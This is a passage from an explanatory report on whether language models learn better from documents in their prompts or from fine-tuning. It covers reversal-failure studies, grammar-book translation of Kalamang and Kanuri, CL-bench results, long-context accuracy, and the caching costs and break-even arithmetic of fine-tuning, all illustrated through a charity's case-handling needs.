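The failure seems to come from word order rather than from misunderstanding what an inverse relation is. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the two explanations in a controlled study and found that models that had seen facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions about equally well.

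### Writing the inferences into the training data

If a fine-tuned model fails to infer what follows from a fact, a developer can write out those inferences and train on them too. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write them. In one prompt, they gave it a single sentence and asked for rewordings and reversals. In another, they gave it the entire dataset plus one document and asked for every consequence of that document in light of the rest. They then added the results to the fine-tuning data.

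This enriched fine-tuning did about as well as the prompt on the celebrities, and better on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. So the reversal curse doesn't show that weights can't hold this kind of knowledge. But the method still depends on prompting, because the model draws the inferences while the documents are in its prompt, and fine-tuning then stores the answers.

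In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found similar results with a different family of models, Qwen 2.5. They wrote 75 plausible but invented news items and 375 questions about what followed from them. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, did poorly even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 to 32 billion weights did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked best when the model wrote questions about each item, answered them with the item in the prompt, and was then trained on only the questions and answers. For the larger models, this worked almost as well as putting the news in the prompt for mathematics and coding, but it helped less with other kinds of news.

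The layout of the training text mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues put the news item before its questions and answers during training, the model learned almost nothing. Because the news came first, the answers were easy to predict, so there was little error for training to correct. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their data, where enriched documents worked better when split into separate sentences. A charity that fine-tuned a model on its manual chapter by chapter could have this problem without noticing.

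Enrichment also has to cover every fact. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts and enriched only one. On the other set, the model drew inferences no better than after plain fine-tuning, so it had learned particular conclusions rather than how to draw them in general. Each time the charity changed a rule, it would have to generate the consequences again before retraining.

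### One stored fact or two

Another way to fix the reversal curse is to change the training task. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry asked whether a model trained this way forms a single representation of a fact, which it can use in either direction, or stores the reverse as a separate fact.

They compared two training methods. Masked language modelling hides some words in a sentence, and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. Masked fine-tuning suits ordinary models that read from left to right. The model is given a copy of the sentence with gaps and learns to predict the complete sentence that follows. If a gap hides Daphne Barrington's name, the model has to predict the name from the film.

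For the nonsense and celebrity datasets, the researchers used BERT-Large for the first method and Gemma-3 4B for the second. For the simple reversals, they trained small models from scratch. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversals near zero in every case.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
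| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the fix works only if training sometimes makes the model produce A from B, which trains the reverse direction even though nobody has written the reversed sentence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the model's internal state as it produced its answer. If the model had one representation of the fact, the states for the forward and reverse versions should have been close together, but they were far apart. The researchers also looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse by subtracting one state from the other and training a simple classifier on the differences. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the models trained by masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with other facts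 about the same A.

Both results suggest that the models store the two directions of a fact separately. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the directions remains possible, and the models were small by current standards. But the finding fits earlier work that Berglund and colleagues cite, in which editing a fact inside a model in one direction didn't change it in the other. If the charity corrected a fine-tuned model's answer about what the Winter Fund covers, it would be sensible to check the boiler question as well.

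### Newer models and longer reasoning

Leading models still show the reversal curse, but much more weakly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted only facts that a model could complete when given the original passage leading up to them. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly 82.9% of the time and reverse questions 74% of the time. When it could reason at length before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

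Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That may be true of Wikipedia facts, which probably appear in a model's training data many times and in both orders. Their finding is weaker evidence about the charity's manual, which exists in one copy and states each rule in only one direction.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning could make up for what fine-tuning misses. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. On syllogisms, it did about as well as with the whole dataset in the prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts, on which it had received no such practice. But direct reversals remained difficult. Asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through more than twenty names, recalling what each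 person was known for, until it got to Dominic Mullins. Because it was still working from name to description, this method succeeds only if the model recalls both the right name and the correct description. Its scores on reversals were well below those achieved with the dataset in the prompt.

Questions that combine two facts show a similar gap. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model answered 95% of such questions correctly with both facts in its prompt, but 14% when it relied on its weights. More thorough memorisation of the first fact raised the latter figure to 36%.

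Fine-tuning has done better than long prompts on at least one kind of inference. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) spread clues to a hidden rule, such as an unnamed mathematical function, over many separate documents. On every task, GPT-3.5 worked out the rule better after fine-tuning than with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt. However, the researchers had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do, made no effort to improve the prompts, and didn't let the model reason step by step about the documents. With better prompts, current models could reason step by step and read far more than 200 documents, so the result may not hold for them. Still, it concerns a different skill from looking up the Winter Fund, because no single document contained the answer and the model had to find a pattern across all of them.

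## Learning a language or a rule system from documents

The answer to a question about the Winter Fund is in one or two sentences of the charity's manual. Other questions are harder because the manual's definitions, deadlines and exceptions depend on one another, so a caseworker has to learn them as a system. A language is an extreme case, because a reader needs to know the words, their endings and the rules for their order to translate even a short sentence. Researchers have therefore used grammar books to test how much a model can learn from a document in its prompt.

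### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang is an endangered language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia. It barely appears on the web, so language models learn almost nothing about it in training. But it has a dictionary and a 500-page grammar book with more than 1,000 translated example sentences. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used this material to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets the documents in its prompt and has to translate new sentences between English and Kalamang.

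The benchmark scores translations with ChrF, which compares short runs of characters in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "boiler" and the model writes "broiler". The reference contains five pairs of neighbouring letters and the model's word contains six, of which four match. Precision, the share of the model's pairs that are right, is 4/6. Recall, the share of the reference's pairs that the model found, is 4/5. ChrF repeats this for runs of one to six characters, averages the precisions into P and the recalls into R, and usually combines them as follows, with more weight on recall:

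ChrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

A perfect match scores 100, but a useless translation still scores above zero because any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 17 on Kalamang when given no material.

In early tests of translation into Kalamang, Tanzer and colleagues reached a score of 45.8 with models whose context windows could not hold all the material. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google then put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 56.6.

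The model's result therefore holds up, but the claim that it beat a human is weaker. Its lead over the linguist was 2.1 points, and the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's score with the full material was 3 points. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, raise further doubts. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and the linguist may have learned from them. In Google's human evaluation, the same linguist, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, rated both the model's translations and their own. The earlier experiments also did not show which part of the book the model had used.

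### Explanations and example sentences

A grammar book explains how a language works and illustrates the explanations with translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated these two kinds of material by hand and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored the results with ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also counts matching words and so takes more account of word order.

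| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations take up about four fifths of the book. Adding them to the example sentences improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and didn't improve translation into English. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers laid out the same sentences more clearly, each with a word-by-word gloss. In that format, the sentences alone scored 33.7, only 0.7 points below the whole book.

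The explanations did help a model given nothing else, but a word list one ninth as long helped more. Aycock and colleagues think the explanations are useful mainly because they happen to mention Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, they could predict the score from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Once they controlled for this share, the explanations had no significant effect.

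For the last row of the table, a search took each word in the sentence to be translated and picked five example sentences containing similar strings of characters. The resulting prompt was under 1% as long as the book and gave better translations into Kalamang. As with Banking-77, most of the benefit came from a few closely matching examples.

Explanations were no more useful in languages in which models already have some ability. In Nepali, none of the material changed Gemini's score much. In Guarani, the full book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the example sentences alone lowered it only to 25.8. Shaw and colleagues cite another study, by Hus and Anastasopoulos, which tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. Adding the rest of the grammar book to a dictionary and example sentences made the model perform worse in all but three of them.

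These results don't show that models can't follow an explanation. The Kalamang book was written to describe the language for linguists, not to teach people to speak it, and a person might also learn more from its examples than from its explanations. A policy manual, by contrast, contains rules written for staff to apply. Still, the results suggest that putting worked cases next to the rules they illustrate would be an inexpensive improvement for the charity.

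### Kanuri, with native speakers as judges

Shaw and colleagues tested whether explanations become useful when the new sentences differ more from the book's examples. They chose Kanuri, a language spoken by about 9.7 million people around northeast Nigeria. They scanned and corrected its 373-page grammar themselves so that no model could have read the digital text in training. They wrote one set of test sentences around words from the dictionary and another around health and aid vocabulary, which the grammar covers less well.

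GPT-4.1 translated about 100 sentences from each set with the dictionary and the full grammar in its prompt. It then translated them again with the dictionary and only the grammar's 2,001 example sentences. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated the dictionary set using the same books.

Native speakers compared each of the outsider's translations with one by another native speaker and chose the more natural. To judge accuracy, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. On the scale below, 100 means the judges chose the outsider's version as often as the native speaker's.

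| Sentences and translator | ChrF | Naturalness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary set, GPT-4.1 with full grammar | 17.7 | 9 | 21 |
| Dictionary set, GPT-4.1 with examples only | 19.2 | 15 | 29 |
| Dictionary set, linguist | 19.3 | 12 | 27 |
| Aid set, GPT-4.1 with full grammar | 23.4 | 7 | 35 |
| Aid set, GPT-4.1 with examples only | 24.3 | 9 | 35 |

Leaving out the explanations never made the translations worse, even in the aid set, where the researchers had expected the grammar to help most. Most of the differences are within one standard deviation, so the explanations may have had no effect.

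The overall quality is less encouraging. An accuracy of 35 means the judge preferred the model's version about one time in six. One English sentence advised people to stay away from anyone shouting in public. After the model translated it into Kanuri and a native speaker translated it back, it read, "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." An aid agency would need to check translations like this before sending them out.

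These ChrF scores are also far below the model's 58 for Kalamang, which supports the complaint that the Kalamang test was easy. The scores rose to between 27 and 33 with simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook.

The linguist did no better than the model, but Shaw and colleagues point out that matching the linguist doesn't prove the model made full use of the grammar. Both may have learned as much from the books as anyone can, or both may have missed something a better method would find.

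### Fine-tuning on the same books

If most of the benefit comes from the example sentences, they could also serve as training data. Aycock and colleagues used the book's sentences to fine-tune NLLB, a small translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights. After an hour's training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. It scored 28.6 into English, about 6 points below Gemini. Training on another 400 sentences raised its scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

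Fine-tuning general language models gave mixed results. Gemini did 6 to 12 points worse after fine-tuning on the sentences than with the same sentences in its prompt. For translation into Kalamang, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B worked better than putting plain sentences in its prompt, scoring 18.5 against 7.3. Llama did best when the fine-tuned model also had glossed sentences in its prompt, scoring 28.8 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

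A book can also yield more training sentences than it contains. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash take a real sentence, replace one word with another from the dictionary, and adjust the sentence according to rules extracted from the grammar. They generated sets of roughly 1,900 to 7,700 sentences in 32 ways and fine-tuned the same model on each set. They tested this on Kalamang, Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland, and Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota. The scores are ChrF++ for translation into English.

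| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Extracted rules in the prompt | 25.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Sections of the book in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on generated sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on generated sentences, best of 32 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

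Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning in Kalamang, but fine-tuning worked better in the other two languages. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a book in the prompt helps most when the model doesn't know the language. But the prompt hardly helped with Mandan, which they describe as absent from the model's training data. Mandan words are long and carry a lot of meaning, and the dictionary in this study had only 459 entries, so the prompt may have contained too few of the words the model needed.

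The comparison is unfair to both methods in some respects. The researchers picked the best of 32 fine-tuning attempts by test score, which makes fine-tuning look better than it is. But they also used the narrowest possible form of LoRA and only three passes through the data, which may be why fine-tuning on more than 700 real Kalamang sentences achieved so little.

Another approach is to train a model to use whatever language documents it receives. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave small models prompts containing dictionary entries, a few example sentences and two short passages from a grammar. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several translations and training makes those with higher chrF scores more probable.

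With Qwen3 4B, ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results on four Romansh varieties from the training data, scoring 60 against 52 for reinforcement learning. On five unrelated languages that were not in the training data, reinforcement learning scored 27, the untrained model 18 and ordinary fine-tuning only 9. This low score fits the earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model a reusable skill in using documents, since its advantage disappeared without them.

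Even after this training, grammar passages were not very useful. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 34.6 with all the material. It scored 33.2 when the researchers trained and tested it without grammar passages, 27.3 without example sentences, and 26.3 without dictionary entries. But the search had chosen the grammar passages by the characters they shared with the sentence. A rule about word order may share very few characters with a sentence it governs, so the model may often have received the wrong passages.

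### CL-bench

CL-bench tests learning from a much wider range of documents. The best score reported by July 2026 was 28.1%, achieved by adding several steps to GPT-5.1 (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*). LLM Stats' *CL-bench* listed a newer model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5% in June. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the leading models of late 2026 may well score higher.

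Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built the benchmark with experts from many fields. It has 500 documents or collections of documents and 1,899 tasks. The experts invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered some real material, and took the rest from specialised or very recent sources. The sets of material average about 10,000 tokens, well within any current context window. Experts spent about 20 hours preparing each set and its tasks. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks (*ContextGuard*, 2026), so models can't rely on prior knowledge.

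In the original tests, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, so a newer version isn't always better at these tasks.

| Category | Typical material | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | An invented financial product | 663 | 25% | 18% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 24% | 17% |
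| Procedures | A product manual or workflow | 471 | 24% | 19% |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data or a simulated world | 199 | 18% | 12% |

To solve a task, an answer has to meet all of the task's yes-or-no criteria, of which there are about 17 on average. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve the task only about one time in six. In Zhong and colleagues' own run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. A model with a low score may therefore still have learned something from the document. But for a charity whose letters must include every legally required detail, this all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one.

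Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and many contained more than one type. GPT-5.1 overlooked something in the documents in 55% of its failures, misapplied something in 62%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. Stronger models tended to overlook less, but every model misapplied the material in at least 60% of its failures.

In one example, which involves the software manual for a fleet of delivery drones, a user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace clearance request that the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

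Zhong and colleagues argue that many failures of this kind come from requirements the user's question doesn't mention. They classified the benchmark's criteria and found that at least 55% concern things like required checks, wording or order, while 23% clearly concern the answer's content. Nearly all of the first group can be traced to the documents, but a reader could work out only 23% of them from the question alone. For example, the charity's manual might require every reply about an eviction to include an emergency phone number. A client won't ask for the number, and a model that searches the manual only for eviction law will leave it out.

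The best of twelve existing methods, which included several forms of retrieval, raised GPT-5.1's score by less than one point. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the document's requirements before it answered, check its draft against the list, and fix what it had missed. This raised the score from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller Qwen model improved by similar amounts. In a related experiment, *From Context to Skills* (2026) raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% by first turning each document into a set of explicit skills.

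The charity could copy the checklist method without an engineer, but the method solves only part of the problem. The model listed 94% of the relevant requirements but still failed 72% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues count only 281 tasks that failed on exactly one criterion, roughly a fifth of all failures, though they describe most failures as near misses.

Everyday material is at least as difficult. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same institutions, has 405 tasks based on group chats, scattered notes, activity logs and similar records. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 19.3%, and the average across ten models was 13.8%. Models often mixed up the people in group chats. A charity that pasted in a long email thread between a tenant, a landlord and a council could get the same kind of error.

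CL-bench shows that prompting has serious limits, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would do better, since Dou and colleagues tested only prompts. Plain fine-tuning did badly on reversals and syllogisms, so there is little reason to expect that training on these documents alone would work.

### Copying, applying and inducing

The claim that a model "learned" something from a document can have at least three meanings, and the evidence for them differs.

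A model may copy from similar passages, which accounts for most of what the Kalamang experiments measured. Copying can be very useful when the charity's manual contains a worked case close to a client's, because the model can adapt it. When nothing in the manual resembles the new case, copying may produce a fluent answer based on the wrong precedent, with no sign that it is wrong.

A model may also apply rules that the document states. Aycock and colleagues found some evidence of this in tasks that depend directly on grammar, such as choosing between a real Kalamang sentence and one with its words rearranged. They kept the book's example sentences but replaced its explanations with a short summary of the language's features, such as word order. The model then did up to 3 percentage points better than with the sentences alone. Ravikumar and colleagues cite other work in which experts improved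 translation by rewriting grammar rules as computer code. The form of a rule seems to matter, so a plain table of who qualifies for the Winter Fund may work better than three pages of prose.

CL-bench includes tasks closer to the charity's work. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The models did much worse at legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and judge a situation, with a drop of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. A charity might reasonably let a model draft answers about deadlines and keep disputed cases for its staff.

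The hardest kind of learning is inferring a rule that the document never states. The discovery and simulation tasks require the most of this, and they had the lowest scores. Within this category, GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, but only 17% of those based on observational records. This may be because an experiment usually varies one thing at a time, whereas records of ordinary events mix many causes together. The charity's files are records of ordinary events. If its board has been quietly refusing grants to people with savings, the model would have to infer that from the decisions, and these results give little reason to rely on the model to do so.

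The charity can test whether the model applies the manual's rules or copies from the worked cases. It could change one rule in a copy of the manual, such as the savings limit for a grant, leave the worked cases as they are, and ask questions whose answers should now be different. A model that copies from the cases will still give the old answers.

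## Accuracy, price and delay as prompts grow

The third premise is that accuracy and cost stay acceptable as prompts grow. The documents in CL-bench average about 10,000 tokens, and models still misapplied them. Together, the charity's 1,000 requests are fifteen times as long, not counting the manual. Accuracy depends on what the model has to do with the text. The best models can find a passage almost anywhere in a million tokens, but they do much worse when an answer depends on many passages at once.

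### Finding a passage

In the oldest test of long prompts, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. This is now too easy for leading models, so developers report results on a harder test called MRCR. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user has asked for many essays and poems, and some of the requests are nearly identical. The model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one of these similar requests. In the hardest version, there are eight of them.

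In March 2026, models that all accepted a million tokens scored very differently on this version. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. For prompts in that range, OpenAI now reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The charity's 150,000 tokens are well below that range.

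Other models still have trouble at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. With prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle, so a charity that uses a cheaper model would be wise to put its most important rules at the beginning or end of the prompt. On a set of real documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for those of around 20,000. The longer documents came with different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

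### Using the whole text

A model can reliably find a fact in a long prompt and still do badly when it has to connect information scattered across it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B three tasks at several lengths, with 30 trials each. The model found a fact at a fixed position every time, up to 28,000 tokens. It was still 90% accurate at that length when identifying the most common words in the text. But its accuracy at following a value through six scattered steps had fallen to about 30% at 16,000 tokens.

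A larger experiment shows what makes the difference. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or roughly 128,000 tokens. Somewhere in the list, five neighbouring strings were in alphabetical order, and the model had to find them. The researchers then changed the question or the list:

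- **Longest run.** They asked for the longest alphabetical run without giving its length, so the model had to rule out a longer one anywhere else.
- **Near misses.** They added eight runs of five that were in order except for one swapped pair, and scattered them through the list.
- **Grouped near misses.** They put the same kind of near misses next to the correct run.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
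|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run of five, scattered near misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run of five, grouped near misses | 98% | 70% | 64% |

These scores are for models reasoning at high effort, with output limited to 16,000 tokens. Most failures happened because the model reached that limit. With 128,000 tokens of output, GPT-5.4 found the run of five 92% of the time, but it still did much worse on the harder versions. With reasoning switched off, it found the run 2% of the time. The number of items also mattered. When the researchers kept the prompt at 128,000 tokens but used shorter strings, so that it held 60,000 of them, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%.

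The charity's questions can have the same structure as the search for alphabetical runs, although a few lines of code could do that search and all three models are older than the current leaders. "What does the manual say about lodgers?" is like finding the run of five. "Does anything in the manual forbid this grant?" is like finding the longest run, because the model has to check every page before it can say no. The manual may also contain near misses, such as six funds with slightly different savings limits. Putting those limits side by side may help, judging by the last row of the table. This does not extend to the worked examples for sorting, because grouping them by category made an earlier model less accurate.

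Models also struggle with questions about totals in long prompts. The OOLONG-synth benchmark joins items from ten sorting datasets into one long document and asks about the collection as a whole, as the charity's board might ask which kind of request was most common last winter. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models have nearly reached the top score on RULER, the standard long-prompt test, but not on OOLONG-synth. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models read many records and answered 174 questions that depended on totals. Their accuracy was between 28% and 43%, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step. They did better when a separate step calculated the totals first. The charity should therefore count its requests in a spreadsheet and give the model the result.

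The newest models have the same difficulty with real documents. Wisedocs' MLCR-AA benchmark tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurers review. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a pass rate of 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%.

Sorting a new request is closer to finding a passage than to reviewing a medical file, because the model mostly needs to find a few similar requests. This fits the results from ManyICLBench, in which sorting held up better in long prompts than mathematics or summarising did. With a leading model, the part of the premise about accuracy therefore looks fairly safe for the charity's mail, but not for questions that depend on the whole manual.

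### Why a cached prompt still costs something

Even with a cached prompt, each attention unit in the model computes a list of d numbers called a query, q, for every new token. It compares q with the stored key kⱼ of every earlier token j, and adds up the stored values vⱼ, giving more weight to closer matches:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

The model compares each token with all those before it, so reading a 150,000-token prompt from scratch takes about 11 billion comparisons per attention unit. If the examples in the prompt are already cached, a new request of 150 tokens takes 150 × 150,000, or 22.5 million, which is 500 times fewer. A fine-tuned model that reads only the request needs about 11,000. The price doesn't differ by the same factor, because comparisons are only one part of the model's work.

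The cache also takes up memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. At that rate the charity's examples would need 98 gigabytes, but an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has only 80 gigabytes. Memory that holds one customer's prompt can't serve another customer. When the researchers ran an 8-billion-weight Llama on a single H100 and lengthened the prompt from 1,000 tokens to 120,000, the chip's output in tokens per second fell by a factor of 77. Some newer designs store less per token, but providers still have to recover the cost.

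### The charity's bill

This table shows what 150,000 tokens of examples cost at the October 2026 list prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The new request and a one-line answer add very little to the cost.

| Model | Without caching | Storing the examples in the cache | Reading them from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.50 | $1.88 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.30 | $0.38 | $0.015 |
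| GPT-6 Luna | $0.015 | $0.019 | $0.0015 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.30 | $0.38 | $0.03 |

The discount for cached text is large, but a small office can easily miss it. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If the charity gets twenty requests spread evenly over an eight-hour day, one arrives every 24 minutes, after the cache has expired. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the day's requests cost $6.00 without caching and $7.50 with it, because the charity pays the higher storage price each time and never gets the discount. If staff save up the twenty requests and submit them together, the charity pays for storage once and reads from the cache nineteen times, which costs 95 cents in total. Anthropic also offers a cache that lasts an hour, at a higher storage price, and charges half price for work that can wait.

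Adding the manual could also change the price per token. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for the entire request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The charity would exceed that threshold with a manual of about 300 pages. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for prompts of any length on its recent models.

Reasoning is a separate expense. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, an answer that used all 128,000 tokens allowed in the alphabetical test would cost $6.40. For questions about the whole manual, the reasoning could easily cost more than the prompt. Reasoning also takes time, and OpenAI charges twice as much for a mode that is up to twice as fast.

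### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning breaks even after N questions:

N = F / (c_prompt − c_tuned)

Here F is the one-off cost of fine-tuning, c_prompt is the cost of answering a question with the long prompt, and c_tuned is the cost of answering it with the fine-tuned model.

For GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $25 per million training tokens, and then $3 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output. Three passes through the charity's 150,000 tokens come to 450,000 training tokens, so F is $11.25. A request of 150 tokens with an answer of five tokens then costs $0.00051. With GPT-6.1 Sol and the examples already in the cache, the same question costs $0.01535. So

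N = 11.25 / (0.01535 − 0.00051) ≈ 758

At twenty requests a day, fine-tuning would pay for itself in 38 working days. But N depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column below uses 30 passes through the data, the number Bertsch and colleagues allowed.

| Prompted model | Cost per question | N with 3 passes | N with 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no caching | $0.30 | 38 | 375 |
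| GPT-6.1 Sol, examples stored once per 20 questions | $0.033 | 340 | 3,400 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, always from the cache | $0.015 | 760 | 7,600 |
| GPT-6 Luna, always from the cache | $0.0015 | 11,200 | 112,000 |

Sometimes there is no break-even point. If the charity used retrieval to show GPT-6 Luna only the twenty most similar requests, each question would cost about $0.0003. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs more than that per question, so fine-tuning would never become the cheaper option.

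The formula also leaves out several things that matter more than the price of tokens:

- **Preparation.** Somebody has to format the data, set some aside for testing, try different training settings and check the results. If that takes $500 of work, N for GPT-6.1 Sol with caching rises from 758 to about 34,000. The charity would need almost seven years to get there, while a bank with 20,000 requests an hour would need less than two hours.
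- **Retirement.** OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model available only until it retires the model underneath, and then the customer has to pay F again. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new users, so the charity could not buy this particular deal today.
- **Mistakes.** The formula treats the two models as equally accurate. If it costs $2 of staff time to put a misfiled request right, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents a question. That is more than the entire cached prompt costs with GPT-6.1 Sol.
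- **Delay.** A long prompt can keep a caseworker waiting while a client is on the phone. Fine-tuning puts the wait before the first question, and again whenever the data changes.

### Training a small cache

Several research groups have tried to combine long prompts and fine-tuning, so that a model answers as if it had the whole text in its prompt, without the cost of including it each time. All three methods described here use a model to write questions about the text and then train on the answers, much like the enriched fine-tuning that helped with reversals.

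Eyuboglu and colleagues' method leaves the model's weights alone and trains a replacement for the key-value cache, which they call a cartridge. It works like this:

1. Cut the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Put one chunk in the prompt and have the model ask a question about it, then answer that question. Five kinds of general instruction, such as asking for a summary or a practical use, keep the questions varied. Repeat this many times.
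3. Set up a small cache with room for, say, 2,048 tokens, and fill it with the keys and values of the first 2,048 tokens of the text.
4. Remove the chunk and adjust the numbers in the small cache until the model predicts each word of the conversation with nearly the same probabilities as it did with the chunk in front of it.
5. Load the finished cartridge whenever someone asks a question, as the provider would load an ordinary cache.

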